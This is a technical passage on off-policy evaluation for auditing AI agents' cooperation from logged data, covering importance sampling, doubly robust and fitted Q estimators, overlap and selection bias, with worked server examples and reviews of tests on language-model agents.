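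*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) uses *marginal* importance sampling as a compromise. This method weights each entry by how often the baseline would reach that state and take that action, divided by how often the logged policy did so. It avoids a long product of ratios, but the auditor needs a record of the full state, including details such as how depleted the resource was, and has to estimate how often the baseline would reach that state.

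The *self-normalised* estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i G_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}.$$

In the one-period example, the self-normalised estimator gives exactly 1.2 however many Highs the log contains, because every High has the same effect. If the others' payoff after High varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.5/√100 = 0.05. The estimator is biased, but the bias shrinks as the log grows. With a single episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is that episode's payoff, whatever the baseline. So when the effective sample size is small, the estimate is biased towards the logged policy's average payoff, and the agent's benefit to others looks closer to zero than it is. If no episode matches the baseline, the estimate is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

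*Clipping* caps the weights. A cap of 5 on the server halves the standard error to 0.057, but it also halves the estimate of others' payoff under the baseline, from 1.2 to 0.6. This raises the estimated benefit to others from 0.72 to 1.32, making the agent look almost twice as generous as it was. Clipping also lowers the estimate of the agent's own payoff under the baseline to 0.7, which implies a sacrifice of −0.34. A negative sacrifice is impossible here, so an auditor who computed both the benefit and the sacrifice would see that something was wrong.

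Medical records give an idea of how bad the weights can get with real data. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) used records of what clinicians did for 500 patients to estimate how language models' treatment choices would have worked out. For the unmodified language model, the effective sample size was 2.1, even after a cap had changed 89% of the step-by-step ratios. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 93.6 from 44,894 stroke patients, with a largest weight of 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Truncating the weights does not fix the problem when the effective sample size is this low. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that truncated weights began to bias a model's training at about the step where the effective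 sample size fell below half the batch.

### How the error grows with the horizon

The five-Highs example is extreme because the two policies differ so much, but small differences also compound over many decisions. Suppose an agent chooses between two options with equal probability and the baseline chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The average squared weight is 0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 1.04 per decision, so one decision reduces the effective sample size by only about 4%. After 100 decisions, the average squared weight is 1.04¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50, and the effective sample size is about 2% of the number of episodes. Researchers call this the "curse of the horizon". In tests on multi-step language-model agents, Liu and colleagues found weights that spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

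A better estimator can't always help, as Jajoo (2026) proves in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*. An agent moves along one of two lanes that look identical to the evaluator. At each step it can stay in its lane or pass through a gate that puts it in a known lane. The first step leads to a lane the evaluator doesn't know, and the final reward depends on the lane at the end. The policy under evaluation never uses a gate, so its payoff depends entirely on that first step. In the log, any use of a gate wipes out the evidence, and the chance that an episode of $H$ steps contains no gate is

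$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{H-2}.$$

The logged policy gives every action a probability of at least one in six at every step, so there is overlap in the ordinary sense. Even so, the best possible estimator needs 43 episodes to be right 90% of the time when the horizon is 4 steps, and 143,982 when it is 24. Seven new runs of the policy being evaluated would give the same accuracy at any horizon. If the log recorded the lane after the first step, four logged episodes would be enough.

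Jajoo constructed this worst case for the proof. Still, an auditor of the server faces a similar case if constant High has an effect that any period of Low would undo. The result also shows that recording intermediate states is valuable, and this may be easier than collecting a longer log.

### Agents that rarely take the selfish option

The server agent was cooperative 90% of the time. An agent that was cooperative more often would be harder to assess:

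| Propensity of High | Highs expected in 1,000 periods | Standard error of the others' payoff under always-High |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.38 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.20 |

In the last row, the standard error is as large as the quantity itself, and more than a third of such logs would contain no instance of High. When an agent cooperates more reliably, its log contains less evidence about the selfish alternative, so an auditor can say less about how much good its cooperation did.

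Selfish agents are easier to assess. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas and found that all of them always chose the selfish action when they played only once. If the auditor already knows that this action is the baseline, every weight is 1 and the benefit to others is zero. But the agent's log can't confirm that the action was the most profitable, because it doesn't record what cooperating would have earned.

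An agent's settings can also remove overlap. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains that a language model at a temperature of zero always picks its most likely next piece of text. Apart from small irregularities in the computation, every propensity is then 0 or 1, and the log never contains two different choices made in identical circumstances.

Without overlap, the auditor can still compute bounds from the range of possible payoffs. Suppose the server agent took High in the 100 periods when the resource was plentiful and never in the 900 when it was scarce, and that the others' payoff must lie between 0 and 2.4 per period. Under constant High, the others would have averaged

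$$\text{between}\quad 0.1 \times 1.2 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.12 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1 \times 1.2 + 0.9 \times 2.4 = 2.28.$$

The others actually averaged 1.92, so the agent's benefit to them is between −0.36 and 1.80, and the auditor can't tell whether the agent helped or harmed them.

Further assumptions narrow the range. If High never leaves the others better off than Low, they would get at most 2.0 under High in a scarce period, and the benefit is at least zero. If High also leaves them with no more in scarce periods than in plentiful ones, they would get at most 1.2, and the benefit is at least 0.72. Both assumptions are plausible for a shared server, but they come from knowledge of servers, not from the log. The bounds also assume that constant High is the baseline, which the auditor can't check without knowing what High would have earned the agent in a scarce period.

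More data of the same kind would not narrow these bounds. Li and colleagues use the term "audit blind spots" for situations that the policy under evaluation would often reach but the log hardly covers, and they note that more logs from the logging policy can't cover situations it never reaches. They propose a limited number of extra trials aimed at these situations. Another remedy is to make the agent randomise while the log is being recorded, and *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that how it randomises greatly affects accuracy.

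### A test on chatbot answers

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried importance sampling on language models in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. They treated each prompt as a one-step episode and the whole answer as the action. Five policies answered every prompt. Llama 3.3 70B produced the log. The other four were a clone of it with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately unhelpful policy.

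GPT-5 graded all the answers, and Landesberg and Narayan treated its grades as the truth. A much cheaper model also scored the answers, and they used a sample of GPT-5's grades to convert its scores to GPT-5's scale. They then tested whether they could rank the five policies correctly by quality using the logged answers, suitably weighted.

With raw self-normalised weights, Landesberg and Narayan ordered only 38% of pairs of policies correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The effective sample size was below 1% of the log for every policy except the clone. They then smoothed the weights to vary steadily with the cheap score. This raised the effective sample size to more than 80% of the log, but the share of correctly ordered pairs rose only to 47%.

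| Policy | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, smoothed weights | Logged answers typical of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

Their explanation is poor coverage. For each policy they defined a region of typical answers that contains 90% of what the policy writes, and they measured the share $\beta$ of logged answers that fall inside it. They prove that the standard error can't be smaller than

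$$\frac{0.9\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise in the grades and $\chi^2$ measures how far the proportions of different answers within the region differ between the log and the policy. Smoothing the weights can't get round this limit. They advise against relying on logs alone when $\beta$ is below 0.7, and only the clone passed.

The share of typical answers seems to be the smaller part of the problem. Alone, it would raise the standard error by a factor of at most 0.9/√0.19 ≈ 2.1, while the total factors for the three policies that failed were between 24 and 61. The changed system prompt had the largest factor, even though it had the best coverage of the three. Most of the loss must therefore come from $\chi^2$, meaning that the log contained answers of roughly the right kind but in the wrong proportions.

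The smoothing may also have directly caused the poor ranking. An effective sample size of 95% means the weights are nearly equal, so the estimate is close to the plain average of the logged answers, whichever policy the auditor is evaluating. A high effective sample size may mean that two policies are alike, or that smoothing has hidden the difference between them.

Faulty propensities contributed too. The clone was the same model with the same prompt, so its effective sample size should have been close to 100% before any smoothing, but it was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan suspect rounding and inconsistencies in the provider's software, and they say they can't cleanly separate this problem from poor coverage.

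A simpler method did much better, ordering 94% of pairs correctly. It collected fresh answers from each policy and scored them with the cheap model. This requires that a grader can judge an answer by reading it, which is true for a chat prompt but not for an agent selling a bike, because the value of asking for $60 depends on the buyer's reply. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) has the same requirement. It weights logged answers by their similarity in meaning to fresh ones, so it doesn't need probabilities.

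Landesberg and Narayan think importance sampling may still be usable when outputs are short or the agent chooses among a few tools. Many decisions that matter for cooperation are of this kind, such as accepting or refusing an offer.

### The probability of an action

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and draws each one from a probability distribution. If an agent answers with one token, say A for Low and B for High, that token's probability is the action's propensity. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) studies economic choices this way. The propensity is harder to calculate for longer outputs.

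The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. Software often reports the average instead. *CollabFlow* (2026) shows the resulting error with two possible actions of two tokens each. Each action has a probability of one half, but using the average would make it appear to be 0.71, and the two would add up to 1.41.

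Different strings can also lead to the same action, and the auditor must then add up their probabilities. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that wrote "go to garbagecan 1." in a simulated house. The software between the model and the house could not match this to an allowed command, so it substituted "go to cabinet 1". The propensity of going to the cabinet therefore includes the probability of every output the software would have turned into that command. Nobody can list all these outputs, so Liu and colleagues scored one standard wording and treated the result as an approximation.

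When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of its answer token can differ greatly from its propensity to choose that action. Suppose the server agent first writes out its reasoning, decides on High one time in ten, and then almost always acts on its decision. The token for High has a probability of about 0.99 given the reasoning before it, but the propensity of High in that situation is 0.1. An auditor who used 0.99 would give each High a weight of about 1 instead of 10. The others' estimated payoff under the baseline would be 0.12, and the benefit to others would be 1.80 instead of 0.72.

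Auditors often can't get token probabilities anyway. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes Microsoft documentation that lists them among the features that reasoning models don't support, and Landesberg and Narayan found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not let users compute the probability of a given text under their chat models. Rerunning the agent and counting its decisions avoids all of these difficulties, because it measures the action directly. Rare actions require many reruns, since an option with a propensity of 0.001 would turn up about once in 1,000.

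### Estimated propensities and pooled logs

An auditor with neither token probabilities nor access to the agent has to estimate propensities from the log itself. Surprisingly, these estimates can give a more accurate result than the true propensities. Suppose 112 of the 1,000 choices in the log happened to be High. With the true propensity of 0.1, the estimate of the others' payoff is 112 × 10 × 1.2 / 1,000 = 1.34. With the observed frequency of 0.112, each weight is 8.93 and the estimate is 1.2, the correct value, because the estimated propensity compensates for the accidental surplus of Highs.

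Hanna and colleagues prove a general version of this. Estimating propensities from the same log introduces a bias, but if the auditor's method can represent the true policy, the bias disappears as the log grows, and in large logs the variance is no higher than with the true propensities.

Ignoring that condition can badly bias the estimate. Suppose a fifth of the periods were plentiful, and the agent took High with probability 0.3 in those and 0.05 in the scarce ones. It would still take High in 10% of periods overall. Suppose High leaves the others with 1.8 in a plentiful period and 0.3 in a scarce one. The average after the logged Highs is still 1.2, because 60 of the 100 fell in plentiful periods, but constant High would give the others only 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.6. An auditor who used a single propensity of 0.1 would therefore estimate the benefit to others at 0.72 when it was 1.32.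 Using separate propensities centres the estimate on the right value, although the effective sample size drops from 100 to 60. The auditor can't make this correction if the log doesn't record whether each period was plentiful.

Text makes estimation harder because two negotiations are almost never word for word the same. Counting how often the agent took an action after a given history would then give every logged action a propensity of 1, because each history appears only once. The auditor has to decide which situations count as alike, or fit a model to do so. Hanna and colleagues warn that a model that fits the log too closely can give the final estimate a high variance.

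A log that mixes several policies gives the auditor a choice of propensities. Suppose one version of the server agent took High with probability 0.19 for 500 periods and a more cooperative version did so with probability 0.01 for another 500. If the auditor weights each High by the inverse of its own version's propensity, a High from the first version gets a weight of 5.3 and one from the second gets 100, and the standard error is 0.27. The auditor could instead use the average propensity of 0.1 and give every High a weight of 10, which lowers the standard error to 0.11.

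Agarwal and colleagues proved in 2017 that this pooled propensity never does worse than weighting each entry by its own policy. It can do worse than a third method, which makes a separate estimate for each policy and gives the more precise estimates more influence. Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, found an estimator at least as precise as all three. It combines pooled propensities with a prediction of the payoffs, and it can be computed without knowing which policy produced each entry.

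Pooling also relaxes the overlap condition, because an action only needs to appear somewhere in the combined log. This could help with the most cooperative agents. If the current version never takes High, an earlier, greedier version may have taken it often enough to estimate its effect on the others. The auditor would estimate the baseline from the combined log, then compare each version with it separately. In the example, the others averaged 1.85 under the first version and 1.99 under the second, so the benefits are 0.65 and 0.79.

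This works only if both versions faced the same mix of situations and the same co-players. If the greedy version ran in a quiet month and the cooperative one in a busy month, the earlier High choices would understate the harm High does when the server is busy.

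## Outcome models and doubly robust estimators

Importance sampling uses only the periods in which the agent acted as the baseline would. An auditor can instead fit an *outcome model*, which predicts the payoffs that follow an action, and use its predictions for actions the agent didn't take. These predictions usually vary less between logs than weighted averages do, but they can be wrong in ways that more data won't fix. Doubly robust estimators use the importance weights to correct the predictions.

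### The direct method

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, call the simplest approach the *direct method*. The auditor fits a model $\hat m(h,a)$ of the others' payoff, predicts what would have followed the baseline's action in each logged situation, and averages the predictions:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat V(h_i), \qquad \hat V(h) = \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid h)\,\hat m(h,a).$$

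An outcome model needs no propensities. If the model is just the average payoff after each action, it predicts 1.2 for High on the server, the same as the self-normalised estimate. A richer model could also use the time of day or the number of other users, which helps when no two periods are quite alike.

The auditor fits the model without regard to the baseline, so it may be most accurate on cases that matter little to the estimate. Nine-tenths of the server log is Low, so a model with a small average error over the log could still predict High badly. Dudík and colleagues tested the method on nine standard classification datasets, hiding the result of every choice except one picked at random. A linear outcome model gave much more biased estimates than importance sampling, which had the advantage of exactly known propensities. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation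 for Reinforcement Learning*, add that the size of this bias is generally hard to determine from the data.

### Fitted Q evaluation

When an episode has several decisions, the model must also predict what the later ones will bring. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, proposed *fitted Q evaluation* for this. It estimates $Q_t(s,a)$, the total payoff the others can expect from period $t$ onwards if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the baseline afterwards. For an episode of $T$ periods, the auditor works backwards:

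1. Fit a model to the payoffs in the last period. This is $\hat Q_T$.
2. For each logged entry one period earlier, add the payoff that followed to the predicted value of the next logged state, assuming that the agent acts as the baseline would from there:
$$z_t = y_t + \sum_{a'} \pi^*(a' \mid s_{t+1})\,\hat Q_{t+1}(s_{t+1},a').$$
3. Fit a new model that predicts $z_t$ from the state and action. This is $\hat Q_t$.
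4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 back to the first period, then average the predictions for the baseline's first action over the logged starting states.

Suppose each High depletes the server for one period, so that another High in the next period leaves the others with 0.6 instead of 1.2. Over five periods of constant High, they would get 1.2 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.6. A log of 1,000 five-period episodes almost certainly contains no run of five Highs, but it should contain about 460 Highs at full capacity and 40 at depleted capacity. Fitted Q evaluation can use these to estimate the others' total payoff over such a run. If the payoffs varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of that estimate would be about 0.3.

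This works only if the recorded state includes everything that affects what comes next. If a third High in a row did more damage than a second, but the log recorded only whether the server was depleted, the estimate would understate the harm.

To estimate the self-interested baseline, an auditor needs two calculations of this kind. The first predicts the agent's own payoff, and its targets assume that the agent takes the action with the highest such prediction. The second predicts the others' payoff, and its targets must use the action found in the first, because choosing the action that maximises the others' payoff would describe an altruist.

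Fitted Q evaluation can fail even if the model is flexible enough to represent the right answer. The model must also be able to represent every intermediate target, a condition called *Bellman completeness*. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, explain that each fit minimises the error over situations in the log, while stability depends on the error in situations that the evaluated policy would reach. Without completeness, this mismatch can make the repeated fitting unstable.

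### Correcting the predictions

The direct method's error is the average gap between the actual and predicted payoffs under the baseline. Importance sampling can estimate that gap, like any other average under the baseline:

$$V_O(\pi^*) = \mathbb{E}[\hat V(h)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[y - \hat m(h,a)] = \mathbb{E}[\hat V(h)] + \mathbb{E}_L[w\,(y - \hat m(h,a))].$$

Replacing the expectations with averages over the log gives the *doubly robust estimator* for a single decision:

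$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat V(h_i) + w_i\,\big(y_i - \hat m(h_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the server auditor's model, fitted to an older log, wrongly predicts 1.5 for the others under High. The direct method returns 1.5, which puts the benefit to others at 0.42 instead of 0.72. The prediction is 0.3 too high in each of the 100 periods of High, and each period has a weight of 10. The correction is 100 × 10 × (1.2 − 1.5) / 1,000 = −0.3, so the doubly robust estimate is 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2.

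The standard error also falls, from about 0.11 with importance sampling to about 0.03. The weights multiply the model's error of 0.3 instead of the whole payoff of 1.2, so an extra High in the log moves the estimate by 0.003 instead of 0.012. The 95% interval for the benefit to others narrows from 0.48–0.96 to 0.68–0.76.

Self-normalised weights would do even better in this example, because every High has the same effect. The doubly robust estimator does better when payoffs differ between situations and the model can predict some of the difference. It doesn't remove noise that the model can't predict. If the payoffs after High varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, its standard error would be about 0.06, against 0.12 for importance sampling.

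### What "doubly" protects against

Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias is the average product of two errors. For a baseline that always picks one action in a given situation, let $m$ and $p$ be that action's true average payoff and propensity, and let $\hat m$ and $\hat p$ be the auditor's estimates of them. Then

$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\,\delta], \qquad \Delta = \hat m - m, \qquad \delta = 1 - \frac{p}{\hat p}.$$

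If either the outcome model or the propensities are right, one factor is zero, so the bias is zero. The table shows the results on the server when the model predicts 1.5 and the auditor uses various propensities for High. The true propensity is 0.1 and the right answer is 1.2.

| Propensity used | Importance sampling | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
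| 0.125 | 0.96 | 1.50 | 1.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.12 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| 0.02 | 6.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 |

With a propensity of 0.125, the outcome model and the propensity are both wrong, but the doubly robust estimate is off by only 0.06. An auditor who mistook the probability of the agent's final answer token for its propensity would use 0.99, which nearly removes the correction. With 0.02, the correction is five times too large. The outcome model alone would be more accurate in that case, as it is whenever the true propensity is more than twice the estimated one.

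Clipping the weights has the same effect as using the wrong propensity. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) clip theirs to avoid extreme values when they use a doubly robust estimator to train models on human preferences (*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*). On the server, a cap of 5 halves the correction and gives an estimate of 1.35. This is closer to the true value than the 0.6 from clipped importance sampling, but it is still off because the outcome model is wrong.

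Doubly robust estimators lose this protection when overlap is missing. Suppose again that the agent took High in all 100 plentiful periods and in none of the 900 scarce ones. The log then has no prediction errors for High in scarce periods, so nothing corrects the model's estimate of 1.5 there, and the overall estimate is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.47. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.003, although the log is compatible with any value from 0.12 to 2.28. Xiang and colleagues show a similar failure in simulations where the two policies overlap only slightly. Most weights were close to zero, so the correction was negligible.

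A confounder missing from the log can make both the outcome model and the weights wrong, because both are estimated from that log. For example, if the log doesn't record which periods were plentiful, the outcome model and the weights can both lead to an estimate of 1.2 when the right answer is 0.6.

The two components must also be independent of the payoffs used in the correction. A model flexible enough to memorise the log would predict every logged payoff exactly, so the correction would be zero even if the model's other predictions were poor. *Cross-fitting* avoids this. The auditor splits the episodes into two or more groups, makes the predictions for each group with a model fitted to the other groups, and averages the results. Every episode still contributes to the final average.

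Kallus and Uehara (2019) show in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* that cross-fitting lets an auditor use almost any machine-learning method for the two components, even one whose error shrinks slowly as data is added. With 10,000 episodes, typical errors of 0.1 in each component multiply to 0.01, about the size of the ordinary sampling error.

When the propensities are unknown, the outcome model that predicts best may not give the best doubly robust estimate. Lee and Paik (2024), in *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy*, fit a propensity model, then choose the outcome model that minimises the variance of the final estimate. They prove that if the propensity model is correct, no other doubly robust estimator using the same propensities has a lower variance in large logs.

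### Correcting a sequence of decisions

Jiang and Li extend the estimator to sequences by treating each period as a single decision whose outcome is everything that follows. Per-step importance sampling already has this form. If $S_t$ is the weighted payoff from period $t$ onwards, then $S_t = w_t\,(y_t + S_{t+1})$. Applying the one-step correction in each period gives

$$D_t = \hat V_t(h_t) + w_t\,\big(y_t + D_{t+1} - \hat Q_t(h_t,a_t)\big), \qquad D_{T+1} = 0,$$

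and the estimate is the average of $D_1$ over the episodes. Here $\hat V_t(h)$ is the average of $\hat Q_t(h,a)$ over the baseline's actions.

The weights still multiply across periods. For example, in five-period episodes without depletion, constant High gives the others 6 in total, or 1.2 per period. If the model predicts 1.5 per period, the standard error with 1,000 episodes is 3.5, compared with 14 for per-step importance sampling. That is a quarter of the size, but still too large to be useful for estimating a total of 6. Bringing the standard error down to 0.12 would require reducing the model's error from 0.3 per period to about 0.01.

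Even a perfect model doesn't remove the noise in what happens after each action. If the payoffs varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 per period, a perfect model would still leave a standard error of 5.3. Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased estimator has a lower standard error than theirs does when given a perfect model, unless the auditor makes further assumptions about the environment.

The method can work over long episodes when the policies differ less. Jiang and Li tested it on Mountain Car, a standard control problem, using 5,000 episodes of 100 steps logged under random actions. They evaluated four policies that mixed a trained policy with 0% to 75% random behaviour. The doubly robust estimate was more accurate than ordinary and self-normalised importance sampling for all four when the data were split well between fitting the outcome model and correcting its estimates.

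### Weighting states instead of histories

Marginal importance sampling avoids the long product of weights by comparing how often each policy reaches a state and takes an action there. This works if only the current state matters for what comes next. In the depletion example, constant High always takes High on a depleted server from the second period on, while the logged agent did so in 1% of episodes. The weight is 100 in each of those periods, whereas the weight on the full history would reach 100,000 by the fifth.

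Kallus and Uehara derive the smallest error that any well-behaved estimator could achieve from $N$ episodes of length $T$ under each of three sets of assumptions. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ below 1 makes each period's payoff count slightly less than the previous period's.

| Assumption about the environment | What the weights compare | Best mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The next step may depend on the whole history | Whole histories | Proportional to $1/N$, if the weights grow slowly enough |
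| Only the current state and action matter, but the rules may change over time | States and actions at each step | Proportional to $1/N$, under a milder condition |
| Only the current state and action matter, and the rules stay the same | Long-run frequencies of states and actions | Proportional to $1/(NT)$ |

Under the first assumption, the error is often infinite over a long horizon. The average squared weight for constant High on the server grows tenfold each period. If payoffs are equally noisy in every period, Kallus and Uehara's formula gives a finite error only when $10\gamma^2 < 1$, which means each payoff must count less than a third as much as the one before.

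The last assumption could be very useful because it makes one long history as informative as many short ones. In the depletion example, it lets the auditor pool all five periods, for an effective sample size of about 62 entries. It also requires that the influence of the environment's past eventually fades and that the log covers the states the baseline would visit. It would fail if the other users learned to distrust the agent or the company changed the server halfway through the log.

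Kallus and Uehara combine state weights with fitted Q evaluation. If $\omega_i$ is the ratio of long-run frequencies for entry $i$, and $s_i'$ is the state that followed, their estimate can be written as

$$\hat V = (1-\gamma)\,\bar V_1 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i\,\big(y_i + \gamma \hat V(s_i') - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big),$$

where $\bar V_1$ is the average predicted value of the starting states. The factor $1-\gamma$ turns a discounted total into an average per period. This estimator is also doubly robust, since it converges to the right answer if either the ratios or the predictions do.

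The auditor still has to estimate the ratios. Van der Laan and Kallus start with a guess, use it to reweight the log, work out where one step under the evaluated policy would lead from there, fit new ratios to the result, and repeat. They prove that, with unlimited data, each round brings the ratios closer to the truth as long as the model can represent the true ratios. The model doesn't have to represent the intermediate steps, as it does in fitted Q evaluation.

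If the baseline would reach situations that the log doesn't cover, no amount of data determines the ratios. In that case, Van der Laan and Kallus count only the payoffs before the first uncovered situation, which gives a lower bound on the total payoff under the baseline if payoffs are never negative. A lower bound on the agent's own baseline payoff gives a lower bound on its sacrifice, but a lower bound on the others' baseline payoff gives only an upper bound on how much the agent benefited them.

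Agents that negotiate in text may not have a usable state. A buyer's next offer can depend on anything said so far, so it is safest to treat the whole conversation as the state, but that requires the full product of weights again. An auditor could summarise a negotiation by the latest offers and the number of rounds left, but must then assume that nothing else in the conversation matters.

### Searching for the baseline in the same log

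These estimators evaluate a policy that the auditor already has, but the auditor has to search for the self-interested baseline. Using the same log to find that policy and estimate its payoff biases the estimate upward. Suppose that 100 candidate policies would each earn the server agent 1.4 per period, and the auditor estimates each payoff independently with a standard error of 0.1. The highest of the 100 estimates is on average 2.5 standard errors too high, so the best policy appears to earn about 1.65. The agent's estimated sacrifice is then 0.61 instead of 0.36, and even a perfectly selfish agent would appear to sacrifice 0.25.

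The overstatement depends more on the standard error than on the number of candidates. It would be about 0.15 with ten candidates and 0.32 with 1,000. Estimates from the same log share much of their random error, which reduces the overstatement. A correlation of 0.75 between the candidates' estimates would halve it.

Selection can also inflate the estimated benefit to others. When two sides haggle over a price, one side's gain is the other's loss. The policy that looks best for the agent because of lucky sales will therefore look worst for its buyers, which makes the logged agent seem generous by comparison.

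Searching too few policies has the opposite effect. If the auditor tries only constant Low and High in every other period, the best candidate earns 1.2 and the sacrifice appears to be 0.16. A bigger search reduces this error but increases the selection error.

To correct the selection error, the auditor can split the sample, searching in one half of the log and estimating the winner's payoff in the other, where the luck that made it win no longer inflates the estimate. In the example, the estimate is then 1.4 on average, but its standard error rises to about 0.14 because it uses half the data. Jiang and Li note that the search and the outcome model can share data, so two parts are enough. If the search misses the true optimum, the estimated sacrifice will be too low on average, which is the safer mistake when deciding whether to credit an agent with a sacrifice. The estimated benefit to others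 could be too high or too low.

In *pessimistic* offline learning, the auditor picks the policy with the highest lower confidence bound, such as the estimate minus two standard errors, rather than the one with the highest estimate, and keeps the logged policy if nothing beats it. Jiang and Li tried this on Mountain Car. Ignoring the uncertainty worked best when most candidates were good, but it led to worse choices when the researchers supplied deliberately bad ones.

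Pessimism can hide the sacrifice of a very cooperative agent. With importance sampling and a propensity of 0.1 for High, the lower bound for constant High is about 1.13. The agent earned 1.04, so the auditor can report that it gave up at least 0.09. At a propensity of 0.01, the lower bound falls to 0.52. The auditor would then keep the logged policy as the baseline and report no sacrifice, although the true sacrifice is nearly 0.4. The report should say that the log has too little data to show a sacrifice, not that there was none.

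### Tests on language-model agents

Liu and colleagues tested most of these methods on language-model agents in four text environments: WebShop, ALFWorld (a simulated house), ScienceWorld (science tasks), and HotpotQA (searching for facts to answer questions). Each log held 256 to 744 episodes, and average episode length ranged from 6 to 30 steps. The evaluated agents were fine-tuned models that had not contributed to the logs.

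Each agent came in five versions, which took a random permitted action in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of steps. Liu and colleagues ran every version in the real environment for 64 to 128 episodes to find its true score, then checked whether each method ranked the versions correctly from the log alone. A rank correlation of 1 means the method got the order right, −1 means it reversed the order, and 0 means its ranking had no relation to the true one. The last test in the table pooled the versions of two agents.

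| Test | Importance sampling | Self-normalised | Doubly robust | Fitted Q | World model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | −0.90 | +0.90 | −0.90 | −0.10 | +0.90 |
| ScienceWorld | +0.21 | +0.97 | +0.21 | −0.21 | +0.82 |
| ALFWorld, first agent | −0.82 | 0.00 | +0.21 | +0.82 | +0.67 |
| ALFWorld, second agent | −0.70 | 0.00 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.80 |
| WebShop | −0.90 | +0.90 | −0.20 | 0.00 | +0.90 |
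| HotpotQA, two agents | −0.52 | +0.13 | −0.64 | +0.12 | +0.81 |
| Mean | −0.61 | +0.48 | −0.15 | +0.10 | +0.82 |

The world model is Liu and colleagues' own method, ADWM. It compresses each observation into 64 numbers and learns from the log to predict the next 64 from the history and the latest action. It generates each prediction by *diffusion*, starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The agent reads the prediction through an adapter and chooses an action, and the cycle repeats until the model predicts that the episode is over. Another part of the model predicts the reward, and the estimate is an average over at least 32 simulated episodes.

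The classical methods were unlikely to do well in these tests. The likelihood ratios were only approximations and spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The logged agents also ran at temperature zero, so there was no real overlap. Because the language models didn't supply a probability for every action, Liu and colleagues' fitted Q evaluation assumed that the agent would always take the action with the highest predicted value. It therefore accounted for how random each version was, but not for what the agent itself would choose. Liu and colleagues attribute the self-normalised estimator's high scores to ties caused by rounding.

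The evidence for the world model is also weaker than the average correlation of +0.82 suggests. Five of the six tests rank only five points, and the 95% interval for the first ALFWorld agent runs from −0.91 to +1.00. The correlations come from estimates averaged over five runs. For the second ALFWorld agent, the separate runs had correlations of −0.50, +0.90, +1.00, −0.30 and +0.80.

The test was also too easy because more random versions nearly always did worse. Based on the true scores that Liu and colleagues report, a rule that ignored the log and simply ranked less random versions higher would have averaged about 0.93 on the five single-agent tests, compared with 0.82 for the world model. Liu and colleagues noticed this problem with fitted Q evaluation, which scored about 0.9 everywhere until they removed its built-in tendency to rank random versions lower.

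The benefit to others is a difference between two payoffs, so estimating it takes more than a ranking. The world model's values were far too high. It gave the fully random version of the first ALFWorld agent a score of 0.54, though that version never succeeded. Some of this error might cancel if an auditor estimated both policies inside the world model. The estimated gap between the unmodified and fully random versions was close to the true gap for ScienceWorld (0.11 versus 0.13), but far too small for the first ALFWorld agent (0.01 versus 0.15).

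ADWM's use of steering also seems to rest on a mistake. While generating an observation, ADWM steers it towards futures in which the evaluated agent's later actions would be likely. The proof that this reproduces the agent's true behaviour leaves out the logged policy's probabilities, which don't cancel in general. With the correct weights, the steering would disappear, because a shop's response to a click doesn't depend on what the customer would do next. But removing the steering lowered the correlation on WebShop from 0.90 to 0.30 in a single run, so it may help with ranking for some other reason.

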